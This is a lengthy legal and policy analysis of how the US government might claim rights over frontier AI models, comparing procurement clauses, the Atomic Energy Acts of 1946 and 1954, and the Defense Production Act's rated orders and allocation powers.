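In the first case, the department uses its standard clauses and pays a company the full $100 million to write the code and train the model from scratch. The department has unlimited rights, so it may run the model anywhere, retrain it, remove its safeguards and give a copy to the company's main competitor. It may demand the weights if the contract lists them as a deliverable or includes the clause for ordering them later. Otherwise, it may never receive the weights, even though it has unlimited rights to them.

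In the second case, the department pays $40 million and the company pays $60 million. The department can use the model for its own operations and share it with other government contractors, but for five years it can't let those contractors sell the model. The model will probably be obsolete by the time that restriction ends. As in the first case, the department's right to demand the weights depends on what the contract requires the company to deliver.

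This second case gets harder if the company starts with its own commercial model and the department pays only to adapt it. The defense rules are meant to separate privately funded parts of a program from publicly funded ones. That works for ordinary code, which has distinct sections, but further training can change numbers throughout a model, so nobody can separate out the part that the $40 million paid for. The company could argue that the model is still a commercial product with minor changes, while the department could argue that the whole adapted model is jointly funded. The law has no settled answer, so the contract should provide one.

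In the third case, the company builds the model with its own money and sells the department access over the internet. The department can send requests within the limits of the licence and the usage policy, but it cannot demand the weights. Even paying $200 million for access would not give it a share in the model. It could offer to buy a copy of the weights, but the company could refuse.

A superhuman AI would probably resemble this third model, because nearly all frontier training is privately funded. The government would then have to rely on its power as a customer or on laws unrelated to funding.

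### The 2026 terms for buying AI

The government tried to use its power as a customer on 6 March 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, published a draft clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause, as revised in June, for its own government-wide contracts, so an agency that negotiated a separate deal could avoid it. People sometimes mistakenly describe the clause as covering all AI that the government buys.

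The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden the company's usual commercial terms and barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies". The government could have ignored, for example, a usage policy that banned a lawful form of surveillance.

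The draft let agencies use the system through "agreed-upon methods" but left ownership of the underlying model with the developer and did not give the government the weights of the company's main model. It also did not require the company to retrain the model. Models often refuse requests because of their training, so the model might still have refused even if the company had dropped its written policy and removed its filters.

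The government would have owned any custom version made for it. This raises the same difficulty as the jointly funded supply model, because a custom version may contain most of the developer's original weights. The draft did not explain how the government could take its version without also taking those weights.

The draft would also have required the company to make a reasonable effort to offer a model and any major new version side by side for at least 30 days before replacing the old one. This would have given agencies time to test the new version, but not earlier access than other customers.

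Contractors objected quickly. In FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, the lawyer Kelsey Hayes called the attempt to override commercial terms "jaw-dropping". The article also noted that the licence echoed the Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic. Others complained that GSA had given companies two weeks to respond to a major change outside the normal rulemaking process. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the licence in *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). The argument for the licence is that elected lawmakers, rather than a software supplier, should decide what the government may do. That is reasonable where the law is clear, but Congress has written few rules specifically for AI, and a company's policy may be the only explicit limit on a new use.

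GSA's revised draft in June pulled back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and gave more protection to trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but objected to duties that developers of open-weight models could not realistically meet. These developers publish their weights for anyone to download and may have no contract with the company that sells a product built on them. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major complaints, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

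GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it applies to new solicitations from 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Companies keep their underlying models, and the government has broad rights over its data and custom work. The final clause probably does not restore the original "any lawful" licence, because GSA had already pulled back from it and then added further protections for contractors.

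The clause took effect through a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its standard procurement rules for a group of contracts. The formal rulemaking is separate, so GSA could still change the terms. The Department of Defense can also ask for broader rights in the agreements it negotiates itself.

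## The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US government never had to negotiate for the atomic bomb as it now negotiates for AI. It paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the war, and it owned the main factories and was the only customer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb) and of nearly all the plants that produce it. That law and its 1954 successor apply to AI only in narrow cases, mainly where a model produces information about nuclear weapons. Congress would have to pass a new statute to treat AI the same way.

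### What the project cost

The project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945.

Converting these sums into today's money gives a wide range, because wages, building costs and consumer prices have risen at different rates. The Congressional Research Service estimates $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, starts from the smaller Brookings total but gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $30 billion to $50 billion today.

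The share of national output is a better guide to how much the country gave up. In its peak year the project took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, the same share as the Apollo moon programme at its own peak. It took only 1 percent of federal spending, against Apollo's 2.2 percent, because the war had made the federal budget enormous. (The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946 and Brookings to 1944, so the percentages are approximate.)

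Today, 0.4 percent of US output would be roughly $125 billion a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned nearly six times that much capital spending for 2026. Even if only a fifth of that spending went to AI, they would be putting a larger share of the economy into AI than the government put into the bomb.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 percent, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Wellerstein argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of science. This also matters for ownership, because even a physicist who fully understood the bomb could not build one without a plant like Oak Ridge, and the government owned the plants. Companies own most of the data centres that train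 frontier AI models, which are the equivalent facilities.

### Army control and private contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project through a new unit, the Manhattan Engineer District, which General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. Universities and private companies did much of the work under contract.

The chemical company DuPont had the largest single construction job, at Hanford. It hesitated before accepting because nobody had run a plutonium plant before and its engineers thought regular production by 1945 unlikely. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government agreed to cover DuPont's costs, protect it against losses and liabilities, and pay it a fee of one dollar. Any patent rights from the work went solely to the government. DuPont's leaders refused a profit because critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First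 World War, though other contractors did earn fees.

This contract gave the government far more than a modern AI company would normally concede. DuPont could not sell plutonium to anyone else, raise the price or set rules on how the Army used it. But the contract did not bind DuPont permanently. Soon after the war, the company asked Groves to find a replacement, and it held to a departure date of 31 October 1946 even though the secretary of war pleaded with its president to keep the company on the project. The government kept the reactors but lost the company that had built and run them. A state that took over an AI lab could lose its researchers in the same way.

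### Priority for materials

The project also competed with every other war programme for steel, copper, machine tools and electrical equipment. A law Congress passed in June 1940 let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. Officials gave each war programme a priority rating, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rank. The Defense Production Act gives the president a similar power today.

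Officials kept the bomb project's overall priority rating in line with other war construction to avoid drawing attention, according to the Manhattan District's own history of the system (1947). The project began at AA-3 in July 1942, rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and reached AA-1 in July 1944. From September 1942, however, its staff could give a single order the highest rating, AAA, if a lower one would not get the goods in time. If the project urgently needed a batch of pumps, for example, it could move that order to the front without revealing how important the whole programme was.

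The Manhattan District wrote in its own history that the project could not have succeeded without this priority. It may have exaggerated, but it is hard to see how the plants could have opened on time if their orders had waited behind those for tanks and ships. Priority ratings helped a government that was already building its own weapon, but they would do much less for one that wanted to own a privately built AI.

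### How much Congress knew

Congress paid for the atomic bomb, but almost none of its members knew it. At first the War Department used money that Congress had given the Army for other purposes. In 1944 it needed more, and congressional leaders helped hide $800 million under the heading "expediting production".

Historians disagree about what those leaders knew. The Congressional Research Service, following Groves and others, reports that they approved almost unrestricted funding in February 1944 and "remained completely in the dark". But the reporter Catie Edmondson found that seven or eight legislators knew about the project. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she cites a memoir in which Senator Elmer Thomas recalls his shock at hearing that a single plane would carry the bomb. Her account seems more likely for those few leaders, because Thomas describes a briefing he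 attended. Almost no one else in Congress knew about the project.

*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how some members of Congress tried to find out more about the Manhattan Project. When Robert Patterson, then under secretary of war, wrote it in February 1945, the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, so rumours of waste had reached Congress. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit Hanford. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the Army, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough list of what the project had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel visited Oak Ridge after Truman had become president.

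The Manhattan Project's secrecy shows how little control a legislature may have over work it funds. The secrecy did not weaken the government's legal claim to the bomb, because contracts and property deeds had already established it.

### Why the government did not need first rights

None of the five powers that make up first rights would have helped the Army much. It did not need priority because there were no other customers. It did not need early access because its own contractors were making the product in its own plants, and no supplier had a usage policy that could forbid a particular target.

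Patents were the only private claims that might have caused trouble. A scientist who invented a better way of separating uranium could, in principle, have patented it and charged the government to use it. The project's lawyers therefore collected inventions systematically. Wellerstein found that by the end of 1946 they had recorded 5,600 inventions, approved about 2,100 patent applications, and secretly filed 1,250 of those applications.

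AI companies had millions of customers before the government became a serious buyer, which is almost the reverse of what happened with atomic energy. A government that claimed first use of a superhuman AI would displace owners and customers who already have rights, whereas the Army faced very few such owners or customers in 1942.

### State ownership under the 1946 act

During the war the government had relied on contracts, emergency powers and secrecy, but afterward the U.S. Congress wanted permanent rules and a civilian body in charge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the Manhattan Project's property to a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent.

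The act went further than any current US law on AI. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. If a private laboratory lawfully made a gram of plutonium in an experiment it had paid for itself, the commission immediately owned that gram and owed the laboratory just compensation. The laboratory might get permission to hold the plutonium, but could not own it. The commission could also extend the definition of fissionable material to new materials that could release large amounts of nuclear energy, without going back to Congress.

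The commission also had to own every production plant, except research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate the government's plants under contract, as DuPont had done. Private research could continue, and the act directed the commission to support it. But nobody could build a device that used atomic energy, even for civilian purposes, without a licence. Before the commission issued the first licences for a new civilian use, the president had to send Congress a report on its likely effects and wait 90 days.

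The act also barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for making atomic weapons, and it revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose, even working alone with their own money, had to send the commission a complete description, generally within 60 days.

### Information that is secret from the start

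The act's most unusual provision covered information. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would be safe. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because no official had to classify it.

Unlike restricted data, other information becomes classified only when an official decides that it needs protection. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. If Anthropic's staff discover a better training method with the company's own money, an official can't simply classify it. The definition of restricted data doesn't require any connection to the government. Read literally, it covers a bomb design that a physicist works out on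 her own without ever having seen a government document.

Under the Act, a person who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it. A person who passed it on with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could face ten years in prison. Contractors could not give an employee access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that employee.

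### What the 1954 act returned to industry

Congress loosened the state's monopoly in 1954 because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Its *Public Law 703* (1954), usually called the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, let companies own and run reactors with a licence. They could use nuclear fuel but could not own it until another law allowed this in 1964. They could also apply for access to restricted data useful for civilian work.

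Congress restored inventors' right to patent civilian nuclear technology, including ways of producing fissionable material, but kept the ban on patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The 1954 act, as amended to July 2024, still has a separate chapter on patents, according to WIPO's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954, United States of America*.

The rules on who may make and hold nuclear weapons barely changed, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out. The category of restricted data also survived, and it still includes the design of atomic weapons. Congress had therefore returned the parts of the technology with civilian customers and kept the weapons. It could separate them because a power station and a bomb are different objects and usually need uranium enriched to very different levels. A frontier model is harder to divide, because the same weights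 can help a bank find fraud and an army choose targets.

### When an AI model produces restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI itself, because model weights are not nuclear material and a data centre does not produce any. It could still apply to what a model writes. If a user persuaded a superhuman AI to work out a practical design for a nuclear weapon, the design would, by the wording of the act, be restricted data as soon as the model produced it, even if the developer had trained the model only on public books and articles.

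Nobody knows whether the courts would accept this. The closest precedent is from 1979, when the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information, and no higher court decided whether the act can restrict people who never had access to secret documents. A company could argue that the First Amendment protects such material. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a working design than a general explanation, since a design is far more dangerous and has less value to public debate.

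Prosecutors would also have to show what the company intended or had reason to believe. That would be difficult if the company did not know its model could design weapons, and easier if government testers had warned the company and it kept selling the model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Such tests protect the public and also give the government evidence that a company knew about a danger.

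The government might go further and argue that the weights themselves contain restricted data. The 1946 act covers any "document, writing, sketch" or other object "involving or incorporating" such data. The list includes a "model", though the drafters meant a physical one. If users could reliably extract a bomb design from the weights, a government lawyer could compare the weights to a locked cabinet with the design inside. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. A developer might answer that the weights hold general knowledge of physics, and that the model works out the design from it, as a trained physicist could.

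Even if the government won, it would gain only the power to withhold the model. It might stop the company from selling the model or sending the weights abroad, but the act gives the government no ownership of restricted data and no right to query the model. The company could also try to train the model to refuse nuclear questions, or remove the relevant knowledge, and then keep selling its other abilities. The government could not use the restricted data rules against a superhuman AI that excelled at biology, finance and hacking but contained no secret information about nuclear weapons.

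### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 looks more promising because it covers every field of technology. When someone applies for a US patent, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency finds that publishing the invention would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and blocks the patent. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it repeatedly. Thousands of orders are in force at any time. An inventor who violates one can lose the invention and go to prison for up to two years. The owner may claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention.

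The law has a large gap for AI because it depends on someone applying for a patent. A patent gives its owner temporary exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works, so a company with a much better training method may prefer to keep it as a trade secret. Model weights are even less likely to appear in an application, because a patent probably could not cover them.

Suppose OpenAI finds a method that makes training ten times cheaper. If it applies for a patent, the government may learn of the method and order OpenAI to keep it secret. Otherwise, the Invention Secrecy Act gives the government no power over the method, and OpenAI has more reason not to apply if the method is more valuable. Even a secrecy order would not oblige OpenAI to hand over the model it had trained with the method.

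### What Congress would have to enact

To bring AI under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress would need separate rules for the weights, data centres, information and people, because adding a line to the definition of nuclear material would not be enough. The table pairs the main provisions of the 1946 Act with what a comparable AI law would have to contain.

| Atomic energy under the 1946 act | Comparable rule for AI |
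|---|---|
| The commission owned all fissionable material and could add new materials to the definition | An agency would own the weights of any model above a set level of capability, and could change that level |
| The commission owned all but the smallest production plants | The agency would own the data centres able to train such models |
| Civilian users needed a licence | Companies would need a licence to run or sell such models |
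| Data about weapons and production was secret without any official decision | Weights and advanced training methods would be secret from the moment they existed |
| The FBI investigated people before they saw restricted data | Researchers would need security clearance to work on such models |
| Inventors had to report relevant inventions, generally within 60 days | Developers would have to report new models and methods |
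| Nobody subject to the act could take part in producing fissionable material abroad | US companies could not train such models abroad |

Government ownership would be the most expensive part of the act to copy for AI. In 1946 the government already owned most of what the act covered, so it had little to buy. An AI law would take property from private shareholders, and the Constitution would require the government to pay them. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, about eight to thirteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

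The rule would also be harder to enforce for AI than for plutonium, which inspectors can measure and which is made in reactors that are difficult to hide. Model weights are easy to copy, and the agency could not reach a copy held abroad. Secrecy would also come late, because thousands of researchers, many of them foreign citizens, already know how to train large models and have published much of what they know. The rule would be most likely to work for new methods that only a few people had seen.

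Congress could adopt the 1946 act's reporting duty without its other provisions. The act required private inventors to describe their work to the government even when they had received no public money. Under a similar duty for AI, officials would learn that a superhuman model existed before they decided what to do about it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill goes further by covering the model's weights, but the company would still own them.

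## The Defense Production Act and how priority orders work

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the US president require a company to fill the government's orders before those of other customers. This power very probably covers AI services that companies already sell. It is much less clear whether it covers a model that a company has never sold, or one with its safeguards trained out. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to get supplies from factories that the government did not own, so it suits private AI companies better than the atomic energy laws do. As of early December 2026, the act's main powers appear to be in force, but they expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them.

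### What the act allows

Three of the act's original seven parts, or titles, survive. Congress let the others lapse long ago, including a power to requisition property.

Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to perform orders that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. To secure that priority, he may require anyone he finds "capable" of filling such an order to accept it. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets how much and on what conditions.

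The Act defines national defense broadly, to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programmes. An agency could therefore use Title I to get an AI model for protecting power stations from hackers.

The priority power does not cover employment contracts. An order could make Anthropic sell computing time, but it could not make an engineer work for the government. This is a serious gap if the government also wants the next model, which engineers would still have to build.

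Congress also protected civilian markets. The president may use Title I to control the general distribution of a material among civilian buyers only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting normal supply. This protection may be weak in practice. In March 2020 President Trump found in one sentence of an executive order that medical resources for COVID-19, including ventilators, met the test, and he let the health secretary add more products. A president could make a similarly brief finding about AI chips.

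Under Title III, the government can lend companies money, guarantee their loans, buy their goods, promise to buy them later, and subsidise production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has drawn on a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. The administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline and had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. A company can turn such money down, but if it accepts, the government can ask for rights in return, as in any other contract.

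Title VII covers information and cooperation. Officials can demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to administer the act or to study whether industry can support national defense. They can also sponsor "voluntary agreements", which let competing companies work together on a defense problem with some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump authorized the use of these agreements for munitions in June 2026. AI developers could use such an agreement to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, but officials could not force them to join.

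### A rated order, step by step

A 2012 executive order divides the president's power to issue priority orders among departments by product. The Department of Agriculture handles food, the Department of Energy handles energy, and the Department of Commerce handles most other products, which would include AI. Commerce's rules are in the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

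Commerce in turn lets other agencies place priority orders. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, each order must support an "approved program", one that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has found necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Department of Defense routinely rates its orders, so most of its regular suppliers have already filled many rated orders.

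Suppose the department wants a commercial AI model to look for flaws in the software of its missile-warning network. Its order must include a priority rating and a symbol for the programme, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), and the signature of an authorised official. It must also state that it is a rated order certified for national defense use.

A priority order is rated either DO or DX. A DX order outranks a DO order, and both outrank unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally. The government reserves DX for a few top-priority programmes, and at the Department of Defense only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve it. Some advocates of a national AI project want the project to have a DX rating.

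The company then has to answer in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) allowed 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, an agency could demand an answer within hours. Commerce amended this part of the rules in July 2024, so the current limits may differ.

A company cannot refuse a priority order because it has promised the same capacity to ordinary customers. It must refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, or one that would interfere with an earlier order of equal or higher rank, and then offer the earliest date it can manage. Otherwise it may refuse on only a few grounds, such as that it does not supply the item or that the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Commerce can override these grounds by directing the company to accept the order.

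A less familiar ground for refusing an order could matter more for a superhuman AI. A company may refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If OpenAI trained a superhuman model and used it only for its own research, it could cite this rule. If it had sold some access to an outside partner, it would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had sold. A developer that wanted to keep a model from the government would therefore have a reason not to sell access to anyone, at least until Commerce stepped in.

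The government pays for what it orders. According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. This protects the government from being overcharged, but it also helps a developer with a strict usage policy. If the policy is part of its regular terms of sale, the developer can argue that the government must accept it like any other customer.

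The rating then passes down the supply chain. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a company to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the original order. If the developer rents its chips from Amazon, it must use the rating to get enough of them, and Amazon must do the same with its own suppliers. But a US rating does not bind foreign factories, so it can't move an order up the queue at a chip plant in Taiwan.

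A person who deliberately breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would matter little to a leading AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

The act protects anyone who complies with an order from liability for resulting damages, including claims by other customers, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering dozens of jets late during the Vietnam War. The manufacturer blamed military priorities, and in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a jury award of more than $20 million to the airline. The court held that the act could excuse such delays even when officials had asked for priority informally.

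The protection does not require the government to reimburse a company if someone wins damages anyway. Companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. The companies then asked the government to reimburse them, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996. An AI developer that supplied a model under a rated order could face the same problem if the government's use of the model harmed other people.

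### An example with 100 units of computing

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity for March and has sold all of them to ordinary customers. In early February it receives a DO order for 30 units. It has to accept, so it takes 30 units away from its ordinary customers. The rules do not specify which customers should lose capacity, so the developer might cut every customer by 30 percent or cancel one large contract.

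A week later a DX order arrives for 80 units in the same month. The developer has no other DX orders, so it must accept this one too. The two rated orders now total 110 units, 10 more than the developer has. The DX order gets its full 80 units, the DO order gets the remaining 20, and ordinary customers get nothing.

| Situation | DX order | DO order | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 0 | 0 | 100 |
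| After the DO order for 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| After the DX order for 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The developer must tell the agency that placed the DO order about the shortfall and give a new date for the missing 10 units. The agency can ask the Commerce Department for help, and Commerce might find spare capacity at another company.

Timing could change these numbers. Companies have to rearrange their schedules only when they cannot otherwise meet the delivery dates. If the DX job needs its 80 units for two weeks, and the DO customer does not need its results until the end of March, the developer may be able to do the DO work in the other two weeks and finish both on time.

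The sequence also matters. If the DX order had come first, only 20 units would have been left. The developer would have had to refuse a DO order for 30 units in March and offer a later date. The same would have applied to another DX order of that size, since DX orders rank equally.

The example leaves out the computing that a developer uses to train its own models. The statute puts the government ahead of any other "contract or order", and a company's own training run is neither. The rules do not make clear whether the developer would have to stop the run to fill a rated order. The answer could matter a great deal to both sides, because a frontier training run can tie up a large share of a company's chips for months.

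If the 100 units were running a superhuman AI, two orders would shut out every private customer without changing the company's ownership or its usage policy. However, an agency may not order more than it needs, so it would need a different legal power to buy all the capacity just to keep it from others.

### When officials decide who gets what

A priority order starts with a purchase, but under a separate power, allocation, the government can direct how a company divides its output even when the government is not buying anything.

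Commerce's rules describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, so the developer might have to keep 40 units free. A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it, such as serving a certain group of customers. An allotment caps how much of a product may go to a particular use. Under the same rules, Commerce should use allocation only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply or would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption.

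The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, the former judge whom Rozenshtein cites. Baker describes the statute's wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader Title I powers to redirect vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies.

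Whether AI counts as a "material" or a "service" could affect how far allocation reaches. Each term probably covers some form of AI. The act defines materials to include products and related technical information, which might cover a file of model weights. Services include work needed for a national defense programme, which fits hosted access well.

The protection for civilian markets mentions only materials. If the government wanted to decide which companies could use a superhuman AI, its lawyers would therefore call hosted access a service and argue that the protection does not apply. The developer has a decent reply in the statute's history. Congress wrote the protection in the early 1950s, when the allocation power covered only materials and facilities, and added services to that power in 1991. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to remove civilian customers' protection by adding one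 word elsewhere in the section. No court appears to have decided the point.

### Whether the government can demand a new product

The most important dispute over Title I is whether the government can require a company to supply something it does not already make. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant to give the government this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

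The wording offers some support to each side. It covers anyone "capable" of filling an order, and a company may well be capable of making something it has never made. But the power to force acceptance exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress wanted to stop companies from avoiding priority orders by refusing them, not to create a general power to commission inventions.

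The best-known precedent for the agencies' view is Trump's March 2020 order directing the health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company had never sold. General Motors had already agreed to build them with a medical company and did not challenge the order, so the episode doesn't show whether a court would uphold such an order.

Commerce's rules follow Baker by default, but they cannot settle whether the statute lets Commerce override a company's refusal. A court would have to decide that if Commerce did so.

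For AI, the answer probably depends on what the government asks for. It has a strong case if it wants more of a model the company already sells. If it wants the same model without the usage policy, the two sides would disagree about whether the restrictions are part of the product. The government could also point out that the statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies how the act applies to AI, said neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording gives the government an advantage on this question.

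The government has a weaker case if it wants the company to retrain a model to remove its safeguards. It could cite the act's definition of services, which includes developing a "critical technology item", but courts may be reluctant to order the retraining. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one case a federal magistrate judge in New York refused. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA than the FBI had. A developer could also argue that its training choices are a form of expression and that the First Amendment bars the government from dictating them. Courts have not settled that question.

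An unreleased superhuman model would be harder to classify than either of these. The company would already have made it, so the government would not be asking for an invention. But the company would never have supplied it to anyone and might need months to make it safe and usable for outside customers. The government's argument would be stronger than for retraining but weaker than for a model already on sale.

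No court has had to choose between these arguments in an AI case. The Department of Defense never carried out its threat to use the act against Anthropic, as Axios reported in *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

### The major questions doctrine

A company that challenged such an order in court would probably rely on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts doubt that Congress meant to give the executive branch a power of vast economic or political importance unless the statute clearly grants it. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

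The doctrine would do little for a company that objected to an ordinary priority order, because Congress plainly wanted the president to be able to move defense orders ahead of others, and presidents have done so for decades. The doctrine would help more against an order to hand over or retrain a superhuman AI. Such an order could affect much of the economy, and the government would rely on general words that Congress wrote with metals and machine tools in mind.

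The government can reply that the act openly gives the president power to direct private industry, so a court would not be finding a large power hidden in a minor clause. It can also argue that the doctrine should not apply in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it in that field. The tariff ruling weakens this second argument, because Trump had defended the tariffs as a response to foreign threats.

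On balance, the doctrine makes a sweeping order riskier for the government but doesn't rule it out. A president would be more likely to win in court with a narrow order, such as one for a fixed amount of access to an existing model for a named defense programme.

### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden used the act on AI in a milder way. His Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use Title VII to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, very large models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

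Commerce began asking companies for this information in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty.

Biden's order still matters for first rights because it gave officials a way to learn about a powerful model before the public did, though it did not give them the weights or any right to use the model. Republicans called this "overreach", Rozenshtein recalls, but a Republican administration later threatened to use Title I, which is far more coercive. The order also makes it harder for a developer to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. Trump's revocation did not change the statute, so a president could restore the reporting duty with a new order while Title VII remains in force.

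### When the act expires

Congress gives the act's main powers an end date and renews them from time to time. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years. Recent renewals have been much shorter. The powers expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them in November with a stopgap spending law. The annual defense bill then extended them to 30 September 2026.

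Congress has since extended the act by about ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, replaced the September date with 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the current stopgap law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The final law almost certainly kept the extension, because the administration was still using the act's financing powers in October. No renewal beyond 11 December appears to have passed by early December, though another stopgap could easily include one.

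If Congress missed the deadline, the president would lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders under the act, along with most of Title III and the power to demand information. But companies would keep their protection from liability, voluntary agreements could continue, and the president could still give priority to work that increases domestic energy supplies. The Department of Defense could also keep rating some military orders under a separate statute, the Selective Service Act. A lapse would therefore weaken the government's claim to an AI service but would not end it.

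### Bills that would change the act

The main proposal to rewrite the law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in February. Several of its general clauses would affect AI.

Some of the bill's provisions would narrow the president's power. The bill deletes the words "or appropriate", so he could give priority only to orders he considers necessary for national defense. He could control civilian distribution of a material only during a declared emergency or disaster, and for no more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. If he tried to reserve the country's AI chips for the government, he would have to give up control of the civilian market after 18 months at most.

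Other clauses would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of "critical technologies" under Title I. If that term covers AI, an agency might use the waiver to remove a developer's right to refuse orders for items it does not supply. The developer could still argue that the statute does not allow such an order.

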